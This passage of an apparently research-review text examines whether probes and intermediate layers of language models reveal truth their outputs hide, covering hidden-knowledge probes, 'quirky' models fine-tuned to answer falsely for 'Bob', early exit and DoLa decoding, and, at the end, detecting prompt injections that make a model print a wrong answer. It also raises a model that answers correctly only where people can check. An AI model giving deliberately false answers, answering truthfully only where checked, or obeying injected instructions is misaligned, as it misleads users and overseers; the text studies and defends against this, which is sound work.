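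so f must exceed about 0.13, or one prompt in eight. Ordinary use probably contains far fewer prompts in which every example is wrong.

Other errors give less support to the claim that intermediate layers are more truthful than the output. Chen and colleagues found that when a user's wrong opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer, the correct answer was never ahead on average before the user's answer took over. On the obscure facts that Ruscio and Thompson tested, losing the correct answer in the late layers probably explains less than a quarter of the failures. That count also doesn't include questions on which the late layers turned a wrong answer into a right one.

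### Hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the probe claim precise. For any method of scoring candidate answers to a question, it defines the model's *knowledge* of the fact, K, as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. *External* scoring methods may use only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while *internal* methods may also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

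In one example, Gemma-2-9B is asked, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probability that the model calls it correct when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
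| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it isn't more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each answer instead, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count toward K. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, although it gives even the correct answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, because K measures only the order of the answers.

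The study covers the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions per model. The questions ask who somebody is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added its default answer, along with the reference answer from a database if it was not already among them. A larger model from another family then marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

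The internal score came from a linear probe on the state after the candidate answer. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than the best of three external scores. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

These gaps are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 and one from 0.60 to 0.84 both count as 40%. A large gap also doesn't always lead to many more correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama but only from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma, the model with the largest gap. K depends on how a score orders all the pairs, while choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

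On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising result is that on about one in six of these questions (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. A score that ranked answers at random would put the right answer above 20 wrong ones about 5% of the time, so luck explains the result only if the samples contained few different answers.

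The probe is unlikely to be simply scoring answers by their probability under the model. Its positive training examples were the model's default answers, so a probe that had learned probability would have given low ranks to answers the model never gave. But the reference answers come from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so the probe may be giving higher scores to answers with the tidy form of a database entry. Adding a wrong name from the same database to each list would test this.

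### Which layer, and who sees the labels?

*Inside-Out* gives no direct evidence about middle layers. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on about 200 development questions, but they don't report which layer that was. If it was the last layer, their results would show that hidden states contain information the output scores don't express, but not how that information varies with depth.

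The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used no labels. The definition requires the internal score to beat every external score. A classifier fitted to the output probabilities would also count as external, but the study doesn't test one.

Kazei found that a classifier could predict many of a model's failures from the question alone. Such a classifier would do badly on K, which ranks answers within a question, because it would give every answer to a question the same score and never rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues also filtered their training questions to exclude facts in the test set.

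How much do labels matter? Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared outputs and probes on three question sets, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Each item had two possible answers. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Question set | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
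| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe scores higher than the output in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. On CREAK, both models' outputs do about as well as guessing, and on BoolQ the two models have identical output scores. Both results would make sense if the outputs favoured one label whatever the question. A trained probe corrects this bias because it learns where to put the cut-off between the labels.

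Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to *calibration*. A score has good calibration if, for instance, about 70% of the answers that it rates at 70% are right. Their probes had much better calibration than the outputs. They also sorted the disagreements between probe and output into types:

- In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In *heterogeneity*, probe and output do well on different questions.
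- In what earlier work called *deception*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers use the word without claiming that the model intends anything.

The deception type was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the probe and the output beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, raising GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. Including the output should not help if the probe simply read a truth that the output misreported.

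The researchers then trained the output on labels too, by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. This comparison favours the output, because fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters than training a linear probe does. Garcia retrained only nine rows of the output matrix, which is a fairer comparison, and this also raised accuracy when the model had to choose among digits.

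Calibration can't explain the *Inside-Out* result in the same way, because rescaling a score doesn't change the order of the answers and so leaves K unchanged. Labels can still help a probe find the parts of the state that matter for this kind of question. Neither study settles whether depth matters. Liu, Casper and colleagues used the last layer for their main results and found no substantial differences at other layers.

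### Probes on the words of the answer

Some of the probe's advantage comes from being applied to a more informative token. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained probes at every layer and many token positions in four models, on ten datasets with free-form answers. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, usually in the middle to later layers.

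The output scores also improve at the exact answer tokens. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe on the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85. The lowest logit in the whole reply, a common measure of confidence, scored 0.63, but the lowest logit within the exact answer scored 0.75. Using the same tokens for both methods removes more than half of the gap. For Llama-3-8B, the probe scored 0.83, and the lowest logit scored 0.74 over the whole reply and 0.79 within the exact answer, which leaves a gap of 0.04.

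The gap narrows further on new tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, it rarely beat the logits, which need no training, even though their measure also counted a probe as successful if it ranked the new answers backwards. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Much of the probe's advantage seems specific to the kind of task it was trained on.

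They also sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. On some groups of questions, the gain was 30 to 40 points. One group with a large gain contains questions on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The most common answer in that group is wrong by definition, so even a random pick would do better. Accuracy over the whole set of questions is a fairer measure, and the probe improved that too.

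In *LLM Microscope*, Liu and colleagues tested depth more directly by training a classifier on the state at the first token of the answer. Its AUROC rose with depth, which counts against the idea that middle layers predict answer correctness best. In another test, however, all six models showed better results for classifiers that used lens features from every layer except the last than for classifiers that used the last layer alone.

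This second result does not mean that earlier layers held better answers. Three of the four kinds of lens feature describe how strongly a layer favours the token the model finally wrote, for example by its rank at that layer. A classifier can learn from these features that an answer is more likely to be correct when many layers favour it. The final layer's features were also the most important when the classifier could use every layer.

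Lu's 2026 experiments raise a further doubt about such probes, because a probe trained on correctness may instead learn whether the model would accept an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answers correctly by default, so the correct answers were mostly the ones the model preferred. Their probe did beat the score from asking the model directly, which suggests that it captures more than the model's explicit verdict, but it could still be a less noisy measure of the same preference.

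### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The survival claim needs models whose output is false for a known reason. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models to study how to get the truth out of a system whose output nobody can trust. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and gave each question two labels. If the prompt contained the name Alice, they fine-tuned the model to give the correct label. If it contained Bob, they fine-tuned it to follow a wrong but fairly plausible rule:

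| Question | Rule behind Bob's label |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Did this author write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| Is this sum correct? | Is the result the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |

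The correct answer to 37 + 15 is 52, but Bob's rules give 62. The answer 57 is wrong by both standards, so Bob's rules are not simply the opposite of the truth, and a probe can't always recover the truth by reversing the model's reply.

The researchers fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The truth and the model's reply agree in Alice's prompts but can differ in Bob's, so the training data don't determine which of the two a probe learns to read.

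To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used a ratio much like the recovery ratio for patching:

performance gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the last layer in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels at the last layer in Bob's prompts. In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best type of probe reached 0.79. It therefore recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling (the rounded figures give 0.26 / 0.34 = 0.76).

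| Type of probe | Alice to Bob, all examples | Alice's easy examples to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression at the end of the prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means at the end of the prompt | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression on both possible answers | 89% | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

The best method appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt, records the state at each answer token and gives the probe both states. The researchers note that the fine-tuning never included such states. For a model that is about to answer, the first two rows are closer to the survival claim.

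*Contrast-consistent search* also uses pairs but needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and uses labels only to decide which end means "true". Its success weakens the objection that a probe just learns the task from its labels. But when the researchers fitted it to all the data, including Bob's prompts, the share recovered on Bob's hard examples fell from 54% to 15%. A method that needs so few labels should benefit from more data, so this is a bad sign for using it in practice.

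### Choosing a layer that transfers

Averaged over all the models, logistic probes from the middle layers kept following the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes from later layers sometimes switched to the model's false reply. Early layers carried little signal. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed the *Earliest Informative Layer* rule, which uses only data from the setting where the probe trained. A layer ℓ counts as informative if

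AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

and the rule picks the earliest informative layer. Here are invented numbers for a model with 32 layers:

| Layer | AUROC on new Alice examples | Informative? | AUROC on Bob's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | No | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.87 | No | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.89 | Yes, and the earliest | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.89 | Yes | 0.55 |

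The highest AUROC is 0.90, so a layer needs an AUROC of at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88 to qualify. The rule picks layer 14. Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC would give layer 24, whose probe does much worse on Bob's prompts. The last column would not be available in a real application. If no layer qualifies, the rule falls back on the middle layer, but this can happen only when every layer does worse than guessing.

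The researchers motivated the rule partly with curves from the same models they evaluated it on, so the 89% and 75% may be slightly optimistic. The rule also assumes that the information a probe needs first appears before the model settles on its reply. For the arithmetic statements Poulis and colleagues tested, truth became decodable only late in the network, which leaves few layers before the model settles on its reply.

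### What the last layer still contains

The fine-tuned model's last layer still contains information about the truth in Bob's prompts, even though the transfer fails there. Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on that layer in Bob's prompts, using the correct labels. Its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the same kind of probe in Alice's prompts. By their ratio, the new probe recovered 98% of the gap.

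This probe's average is too close to the ceiling to be explained by the probe reading Bob's answer and reversing it. Reversal would work fairly well on squaring problems, where the floor is 0.26 because Bob's rule rejects every correct result, so reversing the answers would give 0.74. But on the task about implication and contradiction, where the floor is 0.65 and the ceiling is 0.97, reversal would lower the score to 0.35.

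In the terms of the three-layer example, these models did not erase the truth. The false answer may have outvoted it, or the models may have re-encoded it, and the experiment doesn't show which. Jayabahu's fine-tuned model showed the same pattern. A probe on its last layer failed on conversations with a "rival" until the probe's training data included some of these conversations.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The probes still predicted Bob's wrong answers. The states therefore carry both answers whichever name is in the prompt, and the training labels determine which one a probe finds. Calling such a layer more truthful than the output would be misleading, since it also carries the false answer in contexts where the output is right.

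It is also unclear how much the model uses the truth signal in its middle layers. In one intervention, Mallen and colleagues reflected the state about its average along the probe's direction, so that a state 1.5 units to one side moved to 1.5 units on the other side. Reflection along the difference-in-means direction changed the output more than reflection along the logistic one, but the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where such probes transfer best. They suggest that the effect may be small only because the model handles altered states poorly, as errors build up over the remaining layers.

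They had more success in flagging false replies. For each example, they listed the probe's scores at all layers and measured how far that list lay from those of Alice's easy examples. This distance separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Part of that may come from detecting the name rather than the falsehood. On the question about authors, the model barely learned Bob's rule, so its replies should differ little between the names, but the AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.88.

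### How artificial are Bob's errors?

The fine-tuning strongly encourages each quirky model to compute both answers. Each model is trained on one narrow task with two rules, and a name in the prompt selects the rule, so a natural solution is to compute both answers and choose between them late. The fine-tuning also trains each model repeatedly on the correct answer in exactly the format used in the test.

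An ordinary model that repeats a common misconception has had no such training. It may lack the fact or, as in the errors Jiang and colleagues studied, fail to retrieve it for a particular wording. Mallen and colleagues concede that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry, and that the two sets of answers didn't have to compete for space with much other knowledge. For example, they consider it implausible that in most contexts, including ones unrelated to Jennifer Aniston, a base model represents what she would know.

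Some checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on one set-up. The researchers had used a restricted kind of fine-tuning that limits how much the weights can change. Full fine-tuning lowered the average share of the gap recovered only from 56% to 53%. Using ten or more varied prompt wordings instead of one lowered the average for Mistral-7B from 63% to 41%, but nearly all of that drop came from the methods without labels. The share was also higher for larger models.

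None of these checks removes the cue in the prompt. The researchers would like to see tests in which the model learns errors from ordinary human feedback, with no name marking the unreliable labels. Pandey found that when Qwen3-8B agreed with wrong users, its states still held information about the error. That result is closer to the situation the researchers describe, but it concerns statements already in the prompt, not answers the model has to produce.

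Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case that neither experiment covers, in which a model's internal process never tracks the truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check them. A probe trained on the checkable answers would learn that process instead of the truth, and its training scores would not reveal the mistake.

### A verdict on each claim

The claim that intermediate layers, read through a lens, are more truthful than the output is false in general. Several older models are more accurate at a middle layer than at the output when the prompt is full of false examples, but GPT-J, the clearest case, is slightly less accurate there when the examples are correct. The claim would be more credible if a current model showed the same gain on misleading prompts without losing accuracy on others.

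Hidden states probably contain some information about correctness that the usual output scores miss. A probe's advantage over those scores shrinks when the output-based method is also trained on labels, when both methods read the same tokens, or when the probe is tested on a new task. The best layers for predicting whether an answer is correct range from the middle to the end of the network, so the advantage is not mainly a middle-layer effect. The best evidence that middle layers do have an advantage comes from Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers of statement truth, which transferred better when they used those layers.

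In the quirky models, the truth survives in the middle layers when the output is false, but it also survives in the last layer. Probes on the middle layers are more likely than probes on the last layer to keep working then. We don't yet know whether this extends to errors that models weren't deliberately trained to make. Evidence from sycophancy suggests that it depends on whether the model has to judge a statement or produce an answer itself.

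## Using intermediate layers to get truer answers

Some methods try to get better answers from a model by ignoring its late layers, on the assumption that those layers replace right answers with wrong ones. Others give the late layers more influence, assuming instead that they supply facts that earlier layers lack. Neither kind of method changes the model's weights, so the results are also evidence about what the late layers contribute.

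### Stopping early, with a fallback

Halawi and colleagues removed the same late layers for every prompt, whereas Wynn and colleagues let the stopping point vary. After each layer from 16 to 32, their program applies the output matrix to get the probabilities of the allowed labels. It returns the top label as soon as that label's probability reaches a threshold λ. If this doesn't happen at any layer, the program discards the examples and returns the model's zero-shot answer.

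The zero-shot answer is also the baseline for measuring harm:

loss = (1 if the method's answer is wrong, otherwise 0) − (1 if the zero-shot answer is wrong, otherwise 0)

The loss is +1 when the examples turn a right answer into a wrong one, −1 when they do the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The user sets a tolerance ε, such as 0.05. A statistical procedure called *Learn-then-Test* uses labelled calibration data to find a threshold whose average loss on similar new data is very probably at most ε.

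Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work set negative losses to zero to meet this requirement, which discards the benefit of good examples. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to (loss + 1)/2 and the tolerance to (ε + 1)/2.

Suppose 50 prompts contain correct examples and 50 contain false ones. With correct examples, the method fixes 15 zero-shot errors and adds none. With false examples, it spoils 10 right answers and fixes none. The average loss is (10 − 15)/100 = −0.05, well within a tolerance of 0.05, so the threshold passes even though the model does 20 points worse on the prompts with false examples than it would with no examples. Setting negative losses to zero raises the average to 0.10, and the threshold fails.

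Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the average loss over the whole mix of prompts, not the loss on harmful prompts alone. The average loss stayed within the tolerance on all eight tasks and all four Llama models, and for mixes with 10% to 95% correct examples. At ε = 0.05, their method used 53% fewer layers than the version that clips negative losses. That figure does not apply to a comparison with an ordinary run, because each fallback makes the model process a second prompt.

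When the prompt contained false examples, stopping early beat running the full model on most datasets over a broad range of thresholds. At some of these thresholds, the model lost no more than 5% of the accuracy that correct examples add, and a few stayed within that limit after the researchers allowed for sampling error. In other cases, protecting the model from false examples meant losing more of the benefit of correct ones. The program can't avoid this by treating the two kinds of prompt differently, because it uses only the model's confidence.

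The guarantee is weak evidence about late layers. If the threshold is so high that no layer reaches it, the method always returns the zero-shot answer, so the loss is exactly zero whether or not the model overthinks. A better test of overthinking is whether stopping early beats dropping the examples. With the datasets' original labels, before the researchers replaced them with arbitrary words, the models often did as well without examples as with correct ones, so dropping the examples would not have hurt accuracy in those cases.

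Early exit also assumes that a model settles on its answers to easy questions in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found some support for this in Pythia-12B. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing, and the training step after which the model's final answer stopped changing. The answers to questions that the model learned later in training also tended to settle at deeper layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks, though a settled answer can still be wrong.

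### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the opposite assumption. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more likely in the higher layers. They conclude that the higher layers add factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's should bring out that knowledge.

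Let q_N be the final layer's probabilities and q_M the logit lens's probabilities at an earlier layer M. Each token x gets the score

score(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x), if q_N(x) ≥ α × the highest probability in q_N; otherwise −∞

and the softmax function turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa chooses M again for every token it generates, taking the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final one by *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

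JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q

Unlike KL divergence, this doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions.

Take a choice between Canberra and Sydney, with two candidate layers:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Divergence from the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 20% | 80% | 0.036 |
| Layer 20 | 40% | 60% | 0.001 |
| Final layer | 45% | 55% | |

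DoLa picks layer 16. Canberra scores log(0.45/0.20) = 0.81 and Sydney scores log(0.55/0.80) = −0.37, which gives Canberra a new probability of 77%. Without DoLa, the model would have answered Sydney.

The condition with α is a *plausibility filter*. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability, here 5.5%. Suppose that "Perth" had a probability of 0.001% at layer 16 and 0.1% at the final layer. Without the filter, it would beat both cities because its probability grew a hundredfold. The filter also helps with easy words. If "the" has a probability of 99% at both layers, its score is about zero, but it still wins because no other token passes the filter.

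Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on first-generation Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. The gain was largest for the 33B model, although the share of its answers scored as truthful fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The model had often replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, and DoLa cut the rate of such replies from 38.1% to 8.2%.

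In the multiple-choice version, DoLa raised the share of questions where the best answer scored highest from 25.6% to 32.2% for the 7B model, but changed it by only +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points for the three larger ones. The test has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and only the 7B gain is clearly more than noise. The gains were much larger on a second measure, the share of probability given to true answers, which rose from 46.9% to 64.6% for the 65B model.

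### Later tests of DoLa

Much of the gain on the second measure seems to come from how Chuang and colleagues scored the answers. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's scores over the tokens of an answer without first converting them to probabilities. Ordinary scoring adds up log probabilities, which are never above zero, so each extra token lowers an answer's total. DoLa's score is positive whenever a token has gained probability, so extra tokens can raise the total. An answer of ten tokens that score 0.5 each gets 5, while one of three tokens that score 1 each gets 3.

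This matters because the right answer is the longest option in many TruthfulQA questions. Da Silva and colleagues showed the bias by adding a constant to the final layer's logits, which also raised TruthfulQA scores without any contrast between layers. With proper scoring, DoLa raised Llama-7B's share of probability on true answers from 41% to 52%, compared with 64% in the original results.

They then ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the best answer scored highest, and accuracy on the news part of FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the one factual continuation of a passage:

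| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo-7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-2-70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
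| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen2-72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama-7B improved on both tests by more than chance would easily explain. Qwen2-72B lost five points on TruthfulQA, which is also hard to attribute to chance. The comparison favors DoLa because Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model its best TruthfulQA score. With the original filter setting of 0.1, Llama-3-8B reached at most 29%, so the tie in the table depends on the search over other settings.

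Their explanation is that the probabilities of right and wrong answer tokens both start low and rise sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer has no preference between them to subtract. The late layers may still add facts, but this means they add falsehoods at the same depth.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's formula but uses attention to choose the layer. Its three rules pick the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's, the layer with the most widely spread attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention. On Llama-7B, the last rule raised the share of probability on true answers to 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% for ordinary decoding.

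Results on newer models were mixed. On Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), the rule for concentrated attention reached 59.5% on that measure, compared with 55.5% for DoLa, and on Gemma-2-2B the three rules ranged from 46.9% to 54.3%. But on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa and all three rules scored within about 0.1 points of each other. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four methods reached about 57.4%, against 49.1% for ordinary decoding, even though the first attention rule chose among layers in the upper half of the network and the other three methods chose among layers in the lower half. If the gain there came from contrasting the output with a layer that lacks the relevant facts, it should depend on which layer is used.

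Length bias would explain this better. Sakai and colleagues follow DoLa's original evaluation, and their results conflict with the re-test, which used the corrected scoring. Both teams measured 48% for Mistral-7B without DoLa. With DoLa, the score rose to 56.3% in Sakai and colleagues' 2026 experiments but stayed at 48% in the re-test. Testing the attention rules with the corrected scoring would show how much of their gain is real.

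Many of the differences between the rules and DoLa are small. On Llama-33B, DoLa picked the best answer on 111 questions that the spread-attention rule got wrong, and the reverse happened on 87. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. On Gemma-2-2B, every contrastive method lowered accuracy on FACTOR's news questions, from 67.7% to between 44.0% and 52.7%.

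*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists further successors, such as Dynamic Focus Decoding, which adjusts its predictions according to how much the distributions differ across layers. Layer contrast did poorly in a recent test on confident errors, the kind that matter most. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 versions of it on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and required each version to keep at least 97% of the correct ones. In Mistral-7B, subtracting layer 20 fixed 22 errors but spoiled 16 right answers, which broke the limit. The best reported version within the limit, in another model, fixed four errors and spoiled no right answers. Four successes out of four changes could easily be luck, and they would fix only 2% of the errors.

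In the Mistral tests with stronger contrast, the correct answer's rank also fell from 16th to between 20th and 23rd. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes this to intermediate layers having no clear factual signal for obscure facts, so the subtraction mostly adds noise.

### Opposite assumptions about the same layers

Early exit discards the late layers' contribution, whereas DoLa keeps little else. For a choice between two tokens, let g be Canberra's logit minus Sydney's. Softmax preserves the differences between logits, so if both tokens pass the filter, the three methods decide by the sign of three quantities:

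- early exit at layer M: g_M
- ordinary output: g_N
- DoLa: g_N − g_M

The last expression is what the layers after M added to the gap, apart from the effects of normalisation. The two methods also divide the network at about the same place. Wynn and colleagues allow exits from layer 16 of 32, and Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa subtracted layer 16 in over 80% of cases when Llama-7B answered TruthfulQA questions. Layer 16 was the earliest layer DoLa could choose, so its selection rule may detect little more than distance from the output.

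Three invented cases with the same final gap show how the methods come apart:

| Case | Gap at layer 16 | Final gap | Early exit | Ordinary output | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers add the fact | −1.39 | −0.20 | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
| Late layers promote a false answer | +1.39 | −0.20 | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| The right answer never forms | 0 | −0.20 | Either | Sydney | Sydney |

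The first row is the earlier worked example. In the second, DoLa makes the error worse, raising Sydney's probability from 55% to 83%. The final gap is the same in every row, so a user can't tell from the output which method to apply.

False examples in the prompt belong mostly in the second row. In GPT-J, removing late layers or a few late copying heads recovered part of the lost accuracy, so subtracting a middle layer should amplify the copied label. This prediction is untested, because the DoLa experiments described above used prompts with correct examples or none. Running both methods on the same questions, with correct, false and no examples, would test it.

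Plain recall fits DoLa's assumption better, but mainly when the model already answers correctly. Jiang and colleagues found that correct answers usually jumped in probability at around layer 20 of 32, so forcing the model to stop at layer 16 would lose many of them. DoLa can correct an error only if the right answer is gaining on the wrong one but is still behind at the final layer. In the failures that Ruscio and Thompson studied, the right answer was usually weak, as in the third row, which leaves little for DoLa to amplify. In the minority of failures where the right answer led and then fell back, DoLa would push it down further.

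Late layers may also make it possible for the model to use information it already has. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which studied syntax rather than truth, compared the layer where a probe finds the information with the layer where activation patching has its largest effect on the output. The two layers coincided in base models, but in instruction-tuned models the effect peaked ten layers later. If the same is true of facts, stopping a chat model at the layer where a probe succeeds would be too early.

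The evidence for early exit comes from classification, where the program compares a few labels. Wynn and colleagues examined text generated from intermediate layers and found that its quality was extremely low in the earliest layers and improved gradually with depth. A program that writes whole sentences from a middle layer would therefore lose fluency, even if it avoided some falsehoods.

Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa for open-ended text, where it adjusts the model's predictions word by word. Predictions for function words such as "was" and for words copied from the question settle by the middle layers, while predictions for names and dates keep changing until late layers. Contrasting the final layer with layers in the upper half of the network worked best for short answers, while contrasting it with lower layers worked best for long passages and step-by-step reasoning. They also had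 to add a repetition penalty because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences.

The evidence on open-ended answers is old, though. Da Silva and colleagues left out the open-ended version of TruthfulQA because it relied on a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers, and Sakai and colleagues tested only multiple choice. It is still unclear whether DoLa improves what recent models write, as opposed to how they rank given answers.

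### Detecting a hijacked prompt

A program can also use the intermediate layers to flag a suspicious answer without trying to correct it. Belrose and colleagues tested this on *prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction in a model's input to override what the user or developer asked for. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer.

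For each prompt, the researchers recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for every answer option at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories from normal prompts only, so the detectors had no examples of injections. They treated a trajectory that differed from the normal ones as a warning.

The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on five tasks. On the other four, the better of the two reached 0.64 to 0.81. Detection worked best on the tasks where the injection was most effective. It cut accuracy to between 0% and 6.5% on four of the five tasks with near-perfect detection, and to 49.1% on the fifth. On the science questions of SciQ, where detection was weakest, the model still got 62.6% right after the injection. Logit lens trajectories gave worse results on most tasks.

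But a simpler method matched or beat the better trajectory detector on eight of the nine tasks. It measures how far the state at a single middle layer lies from the states of normal prompts. It did worse only on the harder set of ARC science questions, where it scored 0.57 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.61) and the trajectory detector scored 0.81 (0.77 to 0.84). That gap is far too large to be noise, but one task is weak evidence that the path through the layers carries information that a single layer lacks.

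The single layer's success also suggests that the detectors respond to unusual prompts rather than to a wrong answer replacing a right one. The test set contained only normal and injected prompts, so the detectors might also flag harmless but odd instructions. Adding such instructions to the test would show how often they cause false alarms. Pythia-12B has no instruction tuning, and models trained to resist injected instructions may process them differently.
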